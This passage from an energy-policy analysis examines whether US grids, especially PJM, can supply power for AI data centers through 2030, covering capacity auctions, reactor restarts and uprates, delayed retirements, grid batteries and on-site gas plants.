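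Efforts to prevent those shortages would set AI developers back more than the shortages themselves. Judging by NERC's margin gap and peak demand forecasts, PJM would need roughly 20 to 25 GW more capacity to meet its target margin in 2030. If PJM can't get that capacity, utilities may make new data centers wait years for full service, even though the grid could supply them in all but a few hours of a typical year. NERC's labels do not measure how many data centers would have to wait.

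A normal rating does not guarantee a quick connection. NERC rated the ERCOT grid as a whole at normal risk for summer 2026, but part of West Texas was still at risk because its power lines could not bring in enough electricity when local wind and solar output was low. A developer there could wait a long time for new lines even if there were plenty of power elsewhere in the state.

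## PJM's capacity auctions and what their prices show

PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. At its July 2026 auction, it bought 4% less capacity than its reliability standard requires for the year starting in June 2028, and the price reached a regulatory cap for the third auction in a row. The capped price noticeably raises household bills but is a tiny expense for an AI developer. It has attracted few new power plants so far.

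### How PJM buys capacity

A capacity auction is separate from the sale of electricity itself. It works roughly as follows.

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a delivery year, which runs from June to May.
2. It adds a reserve margin and converts the result to accredited capacity. This is the reliability requirement.
3. It draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each quantity. The price is high if capacity is scarce and falls as the quantity rises past the requirement.
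4. Plant owners offer accredited capacity at prices they choose, and some customers offer to cut their use when the grid is short. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until the next offer costs more than the demand curve allows.
5. Every accepted seller receives the same price, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

For 2028/29, PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of about 166 GW. Adding the target reserve margin of 20% gives 199 GW of nameplate capacity. PJM accredits about 78% of that on average, so the requirement is 156 GW. The requirement is lower than the peak because PJM accredits plants mainly by how they perform in very cold weather, whereas its highest demand comes in summer. The requirement and the supply are both discounted this way, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the peak.

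PJM normally holds each auction more than three years before the delivery year begins. It held the July 2026 auction only about 23 months before, which left most developers too little time to build a new plant in response to the price.

### Prices since 2024

The table, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), gives the price for one megawatt of accredited capacity for one day.

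| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin | Target margin | Auction total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

The price is a poor measure of how much capacity is missing. Between the first two auctions in the table, the reserve margin fell by two percentage points and stayed above its target, but the price rose ninefold. The demand curve is steep near the requirement, so a small loss of spare capacity can greatly increase the price. PJM also began accrediting plants more strictly in 2025/26, so part of the change came from how it counted supply. Two years later the margin fell by four points, and the price barely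 moved because it was already at the cap.

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro that also set a minimum price. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. PJM has since extended the cap to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30.

### The shortfall in the July 2026 auction

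PJM bought 138,318 MW in the July auction, and utilities that arrange their own supply outside it committed another 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW was 6,831 MW, or 4.4%, below the requirement. Closing that gap would take about 8.7 GW more nameplate capacity or a forecast peak about 7.3 GW lower. The 7.3 GW figure is the most useful one to compare with demand from data centers.

The previous auction, in December 2025, was the first in which PJM missed its requirement. PJM initially reported a shortfall of 6,623 MW and later revised it to 6,516 MW. The difference matches the 106.5 MW that customers had promised to cut when prices are high, so the initial calculation apparently left those cuts out.

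Removing the cap would have barely narrowed the gap. PJM simulated the July auction without it, using the same offers, and found that the price would have risen to about $555 in most of the region and $777 in the Chicago area. The total cost would have risen by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have bought only 77 MW more, because nearly every plant that could offer year-round capacity had already sold it at $325. The simulation can't show what would have happened if investors had expected higher prices for several years, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment.

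Accredited capacity on offer rose by 3.4 GW from the previous auction, mostly because existing plants received higher ratings. Before those ratings were applied, the increase was only about 0.5 GW. New plants and upgrades to existing ones provided 525 MW of accredited capacity, down from 774 MW, while forecast peak demand rose by 1.4 GW. Coal plants offered 3.5 GW less, mainly because their owners plan to close them.

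In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), New Jersey's utility regulator says the response has been weak because investors do not know how much data center demand will appear and expect PJM to change the market's rules. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, whereas a new gas plant has to earn back its cost over decades. A few years of high prices therefore give investors little reason to build, especially if politicians may cap those prices.

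### Why a shortfall does not mean certain blackouts

PJM's requirement is the capacity it needs to expect no more than one supply failure in ten years, so falling short of it raises the risk of a failure. The plants PJM has secured for 2028/29 have a nameplate capacity about 24 GW above the forecast peak, so a failure would probably require extreme weather and the loss of many plants at once. PJM can also buy more capacity before the year begins, and demand may turn out lower than forecast.

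The risk would become much worse if demand kept rising and supply did not. Synapse Energy Economics, a consultancy, modeled this for Pennsylvania's utility regulator in September 2026. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in Synapse's worst case, PJM would have supply failures on more than 13 days a year. That is more than 100 times the standard and far above what NERC projects for PJM in 2029. The worst case is best treated as a warning about what happens if nobody responds.

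### What the price means for a data center and a household

A data center that needs one gigawatt of capacity would pay

$325 × 1,000 MW × 365 days = $118.6 million a year.

The actual charge would be a little lower, because PJM requires only 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand. A gigawatt of AI data center costs $30 billion or more, including chips. EPRI's comparison of technology companies' 2025 spending with the capacity it could buy implies about $37 billion. The annual charge is about 0.4% of a $30 billion investment. If the developer spreads that investment over five years, the charge adds 2% to the yearly cost. At the uncapped price of $555, it would add a little over 3%.

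Morgan Stanley estimates that getting power a year earlier saves $4,500 per kilowatt, which is $4.5 billion for a gigawatt, or 38 times the capacity charge. The capacity price would have to reach about $12,000 per megawatt-day before a developer would save money by waiting a year to avoid it. AI companies therefore won't give up a data center in PJM over any plausible auction price, but they may still leave because they can't get a connection or because state or local governments refuse to let them build.

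Households pay the same price for capacity but earn nothing from using more electricity. Divided among PJM's 67 million residents, the auction total rose from about $33 per person for 2024/25 to $245 for 2028/29. This is only a rough guide to bills, since businesses pay part of the total and some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect their customers. According to Utility Dive, Maryland's ratepayer advocate estimated that the first big price increase alone could raise bills in the state by 2 to 24%, depending on location.

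This difference makes the price a political problem for AI before it becomes a financial one. Voters who blame data centers for their bills can press for bans, taxes or rules that delay new sites. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that such opposition is already leading to the cancellation of some large projects and makes AI's expansion less certain.

### How much of the cost data centers cause

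Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38%. Across the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These figures include data centers that PJM only forecasts, so customers are already paying for some that may never open.

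By Bowring's figures, the July auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centers, still more than four times the total for 2024/25. Data centers are the largest measured cause, but the stricter accreditation, plant closures and the minimum price also matter. The capacity PJM bought in July would have cost about $8.8 billion at the $175 minimum, however low demand was.

The monitor estimates that data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's total wholesale power costs in the first part of 2026, a much smaller share than for capacity alone (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Those total costs, which include the electricity itself, rose 46% to $56.7 billion. The share for capacity is higher partly because a little extra demand raises the price of every megawatt when supply is tight.

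Bowring wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction. Data centers would first try to contract for their own power plants, and PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the cost of powering data centers, but Bowring argues that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Judging by the arithmetic above, AI companies could easily afford to pay, but under his plan they might have to wait for the new plants.

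### Whether PJM overstates the shortfall

PJM may be asking for too much capacity. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and of what type, and concludes that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells an energy model that includes a version of this reconstruction, so they gain from showing that PJM's is flawed. But they spent six months rebuilding PJM's model, which is more than most critics of PJM have done.

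The size of the shortfall is sensitive to the reserve margin target that the model produces. Each percentage point of the target adds about 1.3 GW to the accredited capacity PJM requires. If PJM still used its 2025/26 target of 17.8% instead of 20%, and nothing else changed, the July shortfall would be 4 GW instead of 6.8 GW. The lower target isn't necessarily right, and because the model also determines how much capacity each plant is credited with, correcting it could change both the requirement and the supply counted toward it. Even so, a large part of the reported shortfall depends on modeling choices that outsiders have found hard to check.

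The demand forecast is a bigger uncertainty. PJM has no queue for large customers and relies on utilities to report the data centers they expect. In January 2026 it lowered its summer 2028 peak forecast by 4.4 GW, which reduced the 2027/28 shortfall to about 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive. The investment bank Jefferies interpreted the cuts as delays rather than weaker demand. The July auction already used the lower forecast and still fell 6.8 GW short.

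Utilities have since lowered their expectations again. In July, Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, cut its estimate of "high probability" data center demand from 18 GW to 11 GW. Its chief financial officer said it had removed speculative projects by asking developers to sign transmission agreements, as Howland (2026) reports in *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*. In September, 12 utilities submitted new requests to PJM, which is vetting them under stricter guidelines for its 2027 forecast.

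Removing speculative projects, as Exelon says it did, does not delay AI. If Jefferies is right about the January cuts, however, they reflect real data centers that will open later than planned. PJM's published totals do not separate speculative projects from delayed ones.

### The backstop procurement

PJM's rules require an emergency purchase of capacity, called a backstop, if three auctions in a row miss the target margin by more than one percentage point. Two in a row have now missed it by that much, and PJM decided not to wait for a third. Its plan for the purchase has changed several times.

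| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | PJM proposes to buy about 14.9 GW for large customers expected by summer 2029 |
| May 2026 | Its board limits the purchase to the shortfall in the July auction |
| September 2026 | FERC accepts most of the plan but suspends it for five months, and PJM postpones the purchase |
| October 2026 | PJM files an amended plan, with bids due in March 2027 |

FERC's main concern was how PJM would divide the cost. Under the amended plan (PJM 2026), PJM would charge the utilities and other suppliers that serve each area according to how much demand from the area's large customers is expected to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. PJM would publish the results on May 10, 2027. Sellers could get contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day.

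The length of the contracts may matter more than the price. At $555 per megawatt-day, a plant with one gigawatt of accredited capacity would receive about $203 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years. A lender can rely on that income more than on income from a series of one-year auctions.

The new plants would probably still open too late for 2028/29. That year begins less than 13 months after PJM plans to announce the results, and the median US plant takes about 33 months to go from a signed interconnection agreement to operation. At that pace, a plant that signed in May 2027 would open in February 2030. Projects that already have agreements could open sooner, but the backstop is more likely to help data centers around 2030 than in 2028/29, the year whose shortfall it is supposed to fill.

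The purchase may also be very small. PJM will recalculate the target before bidding and subtract new capacity that customers arrange under private contracts. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their demand forecasts, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If lower forecasts explained the whole reduction, expected peak demand would have fallen by about 6.6 GW, or 4%, within months of the auction. That would nearly eliminate the shortfall for 2028/29, but 630 MW is the bank's low estimate, and PJM has not yet confirmed it.

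### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM has scheduled its 2029/30 auction for December 2026. It usually finishes its new load forecast in February, so the auction would rely on a forecast that PJM is about to replace. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, asked PJM to be ready to lower the auction's target if the utilities' new figures justified it (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). The office cited Exelon's cut as evidence that the existing forecast was too high.

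PJM's chief executive, David Mills (2026), refused. He wrote that a change would need FERC's permission and make the auction's timing uncertain. He also expected the price to stay at the cap, saving customers nothing, unless demand fell substantially. Past results support that expectation. In the auction for 2026/27, PJM bought slightly more than its target and the price still reached the cap. The price last settled below $325 in the auction for 2025/26, when the margin was 0.7 points above target. If the same margin were needed again, with the supply available in July, PJM would have to lower its requirement by 7 or 8 GW before the price fell much below the cap. This is only a rough estimate because the demand curve has changed since then.

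Mills also told Maryland that PJM had asked FERC for permission to leave new large customers out of the auction's demand unless they brought their own capacity. This would have removed doubtful data centers along with real ones. But in October FERC rejected most of the plan containing this proposal, largely because of the plan's rules for cutting off data centers when the grid is short of power.

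By November, ratepayer advocates from several states and the market monitor were asking PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM had published no result for 2029/30 by early December, so the July auction's results are still the latest. The auction for 2030/31 is due in May 2027.

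Taking data centers out of the forecast could protect households from paying for them. It would also make PJM's reported shortfall much smaller without adding power plants or reducing the power AI companies want. If PJM adopts the change, a future auction could meet its requirement while the excluded data centers wait for capacity of their own.

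## Reactor restarts, uprates, delayed retirements and grid batteries

Getting more from existing equipment is usually faster than building a new power plant, and Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues call it the most practical near-term strategy. By the end of 2030, restarting reactors and upgrading running ones could add roughly 2 to 4 GW of accredited capacity, and new grid batteries could add another 12 to 35 GW. Keeping old plants open past their closing dates could retain 11 to 29 GW, but these plants already serve customers.

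### Restarting closed reactors

For a few years after a nuclear plant closes, its turbines, cooling system and power lines are often still in place. The owner can restart the plant by repairing the equipment, loading new fuel and getting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to authorize operation again. US companies are trying to do this at three plants with a combined capacity of 2.26 GW.

| Reactor | Capacity | Closed | Restart target | Main buyers |
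|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Late 2025, later moved to 2026 | Two rural electricity cooperatives |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2028, later moved to 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Early 2029 | Google |

Palisades is the closest to producing power. Its former owner, Entergy, shut it down in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec for dismantling. Holtec removed the fuel within weeks but soon decided to restart the reactor instead. In late October 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the reactor could restart by the end of November, as Carmody and Smith reported in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). On November 30 it was still in cold shutdown, with its fuel loaded but its cooling water unpressurized, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*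 (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Small problems at this stage can delay a restart by weeks. In September, Holtec stopped loading fuel because one assembly had tilted, and engineers had to design and build a machine to retrieve it.

Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is ahead of its original schedule. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that its owner, Constellation, still expects to return it to the grid in 2027. The NRC finished its environmental review in September, but Constellation had also asked it for an exemption and three license amendments. Crane also needed grid rights, which limit how much of a plant's capacity PJM can count on. FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights from another plant in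 Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The transfer spares Crane a wait for new rights, but it also means PJM gains less than Crane's full 835 MW, unless the Philadelphia plant would have closed anyway.

Duane Arnold is the furthest from restarting. NextEra Energy announced the restart in October 2025 with a 25-year contract to sell power to Google. Iowa's regulator approved the plan in June 2026, and the Department of Energy has since closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion (World Nuclear News, *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart*, 2026). NextEra is still inspecting the plant and seeking federal approvals. If it meets its target, the restart will have taken a little over three years, while Palisades has taken more than four.

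Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* overstates how much these projects help AI. None of the three is running yet, and the power from Palisades will go mostly to the cooperatives' rural customers. Palisades will still help data centers indirectly by adding capacity to a region that NERC expects to run short from 2028.

Few other closed reactors can restart, because their owners have already taken them apart. Once crews have cut up the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, restarting the reactor would mean rebuilding much of it. At most other US reactors that closed after 2012, including Vermont Yankee and Fort Calhoun, crews have cut up the vessel or the parts inside it. Indian Point, near New York City, shut its last reactor in 2021, only a year before Palisades closed, but Holtec began dismantling it soon afterwards.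 Restarts are therefore unlikely to provide more than 2.3 GW by 2030.

### Getting more power from running reactors

An uprate is a permanent increase in the output of an existing reactor. The NRC limits how much heat each reactor may produce, and most reactors were designed with some room above that limit. To use that room, the owner has to show that the plant would still be safe at higher power and replace any equipment that can't handle the extra steam. *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, describes three main types of uprate.

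| Type | How it works | Increase | Time needed | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Better flow meters reduce the safety margin needed for measurement error | 1–2% | 2–3 years | About $1,400 |
| Stretch | The reactor uses spare margin in its original design | Up to about 7% | 5–7 years | Over $3,000 |
| Extended | New fuel arrangements produce more heat, and larger turbines, pumps and transformers handle the steam | 7–20% | Similar to stretch | Similar to stretch |

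Uprates are a proven technology. The NRC has approved 172 of them, which together added about 8 GW, as much as eight large reactors. Fidlow estimates that US reactors could gain over 4 GW more if each matched the level that similar reactors have already reached. *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 8 GW. Owners can also install turbines that produce more electricity from the same heat. Fidlow estimates that these and other efficiency improvements can together add more than 50 MW per reactor.

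Most of this potential will come too late for 2030. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in March 2026, lists 32 uprates totaling about 2.4 GW, but owners expect to apply for only 1.2 GW of that by the end of 2027. The NRC aims to review an extended uprate in 12 months. The owner then has to install the equipment during a refueling outage, which happens every 18 to 24 months, and large projects often need more than one. An owner that applies in late 2027 could therefore finish in 2029 or 2030, and one that applies in 2029 would probably finish after 2030.

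Waiting for equipment may delay these projects longer than NRC review. Fidlow reports backlogs of more than five years for some equipment, partly because nuclear plants compete with other industries for the same transformers and turbines. The NRC has lost experience with this work, having approved no stretch or extended uprate since 2017. An uprate may also need a new interconnection study, although several grid operators plan to fast-track them.

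Technology companies have begun paying for uprates, but their announcements rarely emphasize the completion dates. In October 2026, Google agreed to buy 890 MW from uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in PJM. Writing for Google in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) says the uprates will be complete "before the end of 2032". She also expects Google's nuclear agreements to provide almost a quarter (about 1.2 GW) of a national goal of 5 GW by the end of the decade. Duane Arnold accounts for half of Google's share, leaving about 0.6 GW for all of its uprates by then. Amazon has a similar contract for 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

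Meta's contract with the power company Vistra supports 433 MW of uprates in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which will take longer still. In the NRC's list, Vistra's first application is due in late 2029 and its last in 2032, so almost none of that power is likely to be available by the end of 2030.

Adding these deals to the NRC's 2.4 GW would double-count some capacity, because the NRC's list already includes the four Vistra reactors and 12 applications from Constellation. The $5 billion federal loan that Patel (2026) describes in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan for 1.1 GW of Nuclear* probably overlaps with the deals too, since the Google and Amazon contracts also total almost 1.1 GW.

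The government looks unlikely to meet its goal for adding nuclear capacity. The Department of Energy's *The Nation's Nuclear Reactor Fleet Is on the Rise* sets a target of 2.5 GW of additional capacity by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029, from restarts, uprates and more efficient operation. If Palisades and Crane both run by the end of 2027, they will provide 1.6 GW, and uprates would have to supply most of the other 0.9 GW within a year. All three restarts and every uprate on the NRC's list would total 4.7 GW, which is below the 2029 target, and owners won't apply for some of those uprates until after 2029.

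Cost is not the main obstacle. Constellation plans to spend more than $4.3 billion on the uprates for Google, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. Morgan Stanley estimates that a developer saves close to that much per kilowatt by getting power one year earlier, and the uprates should last for decades.

### Keeping old plants open

Delaying plant retirements is the quickest way to have more generating capacity in 2028. An owner can postpone a closure within weeks if the plant still works, but may need to buy fuel, rehire staff and do maintenance it skipped because it expected to close the plant.

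The federal government has forced some owners to delay retirements. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order a power plant to run in an emergency. On May 23, 2025, the department used it to keep open J.H. Campbell, a 1,420 MW coal plant in Michigan, eight days before it was due to close. A week later it issued a similar order for two gas- and oil-fired units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, totaling 760 MW. By the end of 2025 it had added coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, bringing the total to a little over 4 GW. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) cites a Sierra Club count that now covers plants in six states.

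Crane is taking over 760 MW of grid rights from a plant in Philadelphia, which equals Eddystone's capacity. If that plant is Eddystone, PJM can't count on the full capacity of both Eddystone and Crane.

Utilities have also postponed many closures without an emergency order. In 2025, Georgia Power won approval to run a coal unit at Plant Scherer into the mid-2030s instead of closing it by the end of 2028. *America's Electricity Gap*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, finds that coal plants are closing at the slowest pace since 2010 because grids need them to meet rising demand. These decisions probably matter more than the emergency orders. RAND's figures imply that about 44 GW of accredited gas and coal capacity was due to close by 2030, ten times the nameplate capacity covered by the 2025 orders.

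#### Retained capacity and new capacity

Delaying a plant's retirement prevents a loss of capacity, but existing customers already use its power. Suppose a region has 100 GW of accredited capacity and needs all of it. It plans to open 8 GW of new plants and close 5 GW of old ones by 2030, for a total of 103 GW. If the old plants stay open, it will have 108 GW. Data centers and other new customers can then use 8 GW instead of 3 GW, but all of that 8 GW comes from the new plants.

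A postponed closure reduces a published shortfall only if the forecast assumed the plant would close. RAND deducts retirements from new supply, so each gigawatt postponed reduces its shortfall by a gigawatt. A forecast that starts from today's capacity and assumes no closures already includes the old plants, and adding them again would count them twice. Owners also change their plans, so some of the 44 GW of retirements in RAND's forecast may no longer be due to close.

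Campbell is unusual because its owner, Consumers Energy, had already arranged more than enough capacity to replace it. Keeping the plant open therefore leaves the region with more capacity than planned, provided that Campbell works when the grid needs it.

#### Condition and cost

Campbell is 64 years old, and its record since the first order is poor. Opponents of the order told the court that one unit failed during grid stress on June 23, 2025, and that another had been out of service since the day of the order (Greene, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*). An order can require a plant to be available, but it doesn't fix the equipment, and owners often spend less on maintenance as a closing date approaches. Planners should therefore count on less than the nameplate capacity of these plants.

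Consumers Energy reported net costs of $259 million for keeping Campbell open through June 2026. That is about $640,000 a day, or $450 a day for each megawatt of nameplate capacity. PJM's capped price is $325 a day for each megawatt of accredited capacity, so Campbell is expensive even before accounting for its broken units. By November the total had passed $300 million, as Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The Sierra Club, which opposes the orders, puts the cost of all the plants they cover at more than $600 million.

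An AI developer could easily afford Campbell's cost of about $165 per kilowatt a year, which is less than a twentieth of what Morgan Stanley estimates a year's delay costs a data center. But the utility wants to recover the money from its customers, most of whom gain nothing when a data center connects sooner.

#### The court ruling

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit threw out the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The three-judge panel held that the department can use its emergency power only when an electricity shortage threatens substantial harm and requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. Michigan's regulator and MISO had approved the plant's closure after years of review, so the department could not treat it as a sudden emergency. The court said the power is meant for short crises such as storms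 and wars, not as a substitute for the states' long-term planning.

The department asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November, the department issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs through February 12, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). The ruling covered only the first order, but its reasoning would apply to most closures that an owner has planned and a state has approved. If the ruling stands, the department will find it hard to keep using such orders to delay those closures.

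The orders would be a weak basis for new data centers even if the department won. The seven Campbell orders have lasted about 90 days each, but a data center needs power for many years. A utility that wants to rely on an old plant in 2030 has to commit to it now, so that the owner can justify new parts and long-term fuel contracts. The court ruling does not stop utilities from making that commitment voluntarily.

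### Grid batteries

Batteries are the fastest-growing of the four sources. A grid battery produces no energy and loses about 15% of what it stores, but it can move spare energy from the night or midday to the few hours when the grid lacks capacity.

Apricitas, citing official projections from 2026, expects US battery capacity to double in two years to almost 90 GW, with 22 GW due in the first year. Construction often takes only about a year because a battery site consists mostly of factory-made containers. More than half of the 22 GW is going to Texas, where plants can connect without waiting for distant grid upgrades. Elsewhere, the main obstacle is interconnection. Tariffs on batteries and transformers also raise costs. Domestic battery production has tripled since late 2019, but the US still imported $19.6 billion more in batteries than it exported in 2025.

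The 90 GW is nameplate capacity, and most grid batteries can deliver their maximum output for only about two to four hours. Planners therefore credit batteries with much less than their full capacity. PJM, for example, has recently credited four-hour batteries with 50–60% of it.

#### Why each new battery counts for less

The first batteries on a grid are very valuable because they only have to cover the top of a short peak. They leave a lower but longer peak behind, so the next ones have to run for more hours to reduce it further. Once the remaining peak is longer than four hours, the value of another four-hour battery is roughly:

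accredited share = 4 ÷ length of the remaining peak in hours

A new 1 GW battery with four hours of storage can lower the remaining peak by 1 GW if that peak lasts four hours, by 0.5 GW if it lasts eight and by 0.25 GW if it lasts 16. Batteries with more storage lose value more slowly as the peak lengthens, but they cost more. Solar power slows the decline in summer because it covers the afternoon and leaves a shorter peak after sunset. New data centers speed it up because they add the same demand in every hour, which lengthens the time when the grid is short of power.

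#### An evening peak and a three-day cold spell

Suppose a 1 GW data center connects to a grid that has no spare capacity at peak demand. To serve it, the utility builds a battery that can deliver 1 GW for four hours, or 4 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

On a hot summer day, the grid is short by 1 GW from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., and the battery covers the whole shortage. Recharging it then takes 4.7 GWh, including losses, or about 0.6 GW for eight hours. Other plants can spare that much overnight, so the battery is full again by the next evening.

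In a three-day cold spell, heating keeps demand high day and night, and solar farms produce little. Suppose the grid is short by 1 GW for 18 hours each day and has only 0.4 GW to spare in the other six.

1. The total shortage is 3 × 18 hours × 1 GW, or 54 GWh.
2. The battery starts full and delivers 4 GWh.
3. It can recharge partially twice, between the first and second days and between the second and third. Each time it stores enough to deliver 0.4 GW × 6 hours × 85%, or about 2 GWh.
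4. It delivers about 8 GWh in all, or 15% of the shortage.

A second battery of the same size would raise this only to about 22%, because the grid has no more spare power to charge it. The utility would need a plant that can run for days, or the data center would have to cut its use or run its own generators. This is why batteries help summer-peaking grids more than PJM, where the greatest risk is in winter.

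A battery can still let a data center connect years earlier if the data center and the utility agree on what happens in the rare long shortages. A utility that insists on full service every hour will count little of the battery's capacity toward meeting demand.

### Accredited capacity by 2028 and 2030

The ranges in the table below are rough estimates of what each source could add or retain by the end of the year, compared with December 2026. They rest on these assumptions:

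- **Restarts:** Planners accredit 95% of a reactor's nameplate capacity. The low figures assume that Crane opens after 2028 and Duane Arnold after 2030.
- **Uprates:** By 2028, only the smallest projects and perhaps one or two early large ones are finished. By 2030, owners complete between less than half of the 1.2 GW they expect to file by the end of 2027 and all of it plus part of the following year's.
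- **Batteries:** Developers add 15 to 22 GW of nameplate capacity a year. Planners accredit 30 to 50% of what is added by 2028. For everything added by 2030, the average falls to 20 to 40%.
- **Delayed retirements:** Between a quarter and two-thirds of the 44 GW implied by RAND's figures stays open in 2030. About three-fifths of those closures were due by 2028.

The battery estimate is the least certain and accounts for about 90% of the new capacity. Sercy and Reed's estimate of 55 GW for 2030 is higher, but it also includes solar farms with batteries and projects that have opened since 2025. Only the 2 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the table could run continuously through a long cold spell. Other customers will need some of the capacity from every source, so less will be available to AI than each figure shows.

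| Source | Type | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor restarts | New | 0.8–1.6 GW | 1.6–2.1 GW |
| Reactor uprates | New | 0.1–0.4 GW | 0.5–1.5 GW |
| Grid batteries | New | 9–22 GW | 12–35 GW |
| **All new capacity** | | **10–24 GW** | **14–39 GW** |
| Delayed retirements | Retained | 7–18 GW | 11–29 GW |

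## Power plants built at the data center

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build a power plant on its own site, usually fueled by natural gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such plants, but forecasts that only about 3 GW of computing equipment will run on them by the end of 2026.

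### Why developers pay for their own plants

Morgan Stanley predicted in January 2025 that developers would turn to gas turbines and fuel cells, largely because grid connections take too long (Behr, 2025, *Wall Street predicts gas will power data center boom*). On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but Morgan Stanley's figure for idle equipment suggests that developers gain far more than the extra cost by starting early. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud company earns $10 to $12 billion a year from each gigawatt. Opening a 200 MW data center six months early would bring in $1 to $1.2 billion. A 200 MW plant built from small gas turbines costs $300 to $400 million, excluding spare units.

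Holbrook and colleagues estimate much higher revenue from selling access to AI models, up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, and put the cost of a plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that revenue, a plant pays for itself in about 20 days, but only if every chip serves paying customers and someone else has paid for the chips. At the older revenue estimate, it takes five or six months, which is still less than the wait for most grid connections.

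Chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as power, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). If the price of power tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would therefore rise by less than a fifth.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, but they are also the slowest to build. Developers who need power sooner choose smaller machines. Some use aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, or industrial turbines, which are designed for use on the ground. Others use reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it.

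Most of the figures below are Pandey and colleagues' estimates from December 2025. The efficiencies of small turbines and fuel cells are derived from the group's comparisons and fuel-use figures.

| Type | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle | About 400 MW per gas turbine | Usually below small turbines | 3–4 years | 2–2.5 years | Over 60% |
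| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 12–18 months | Up to 10 months | Better than turbines at partial load |
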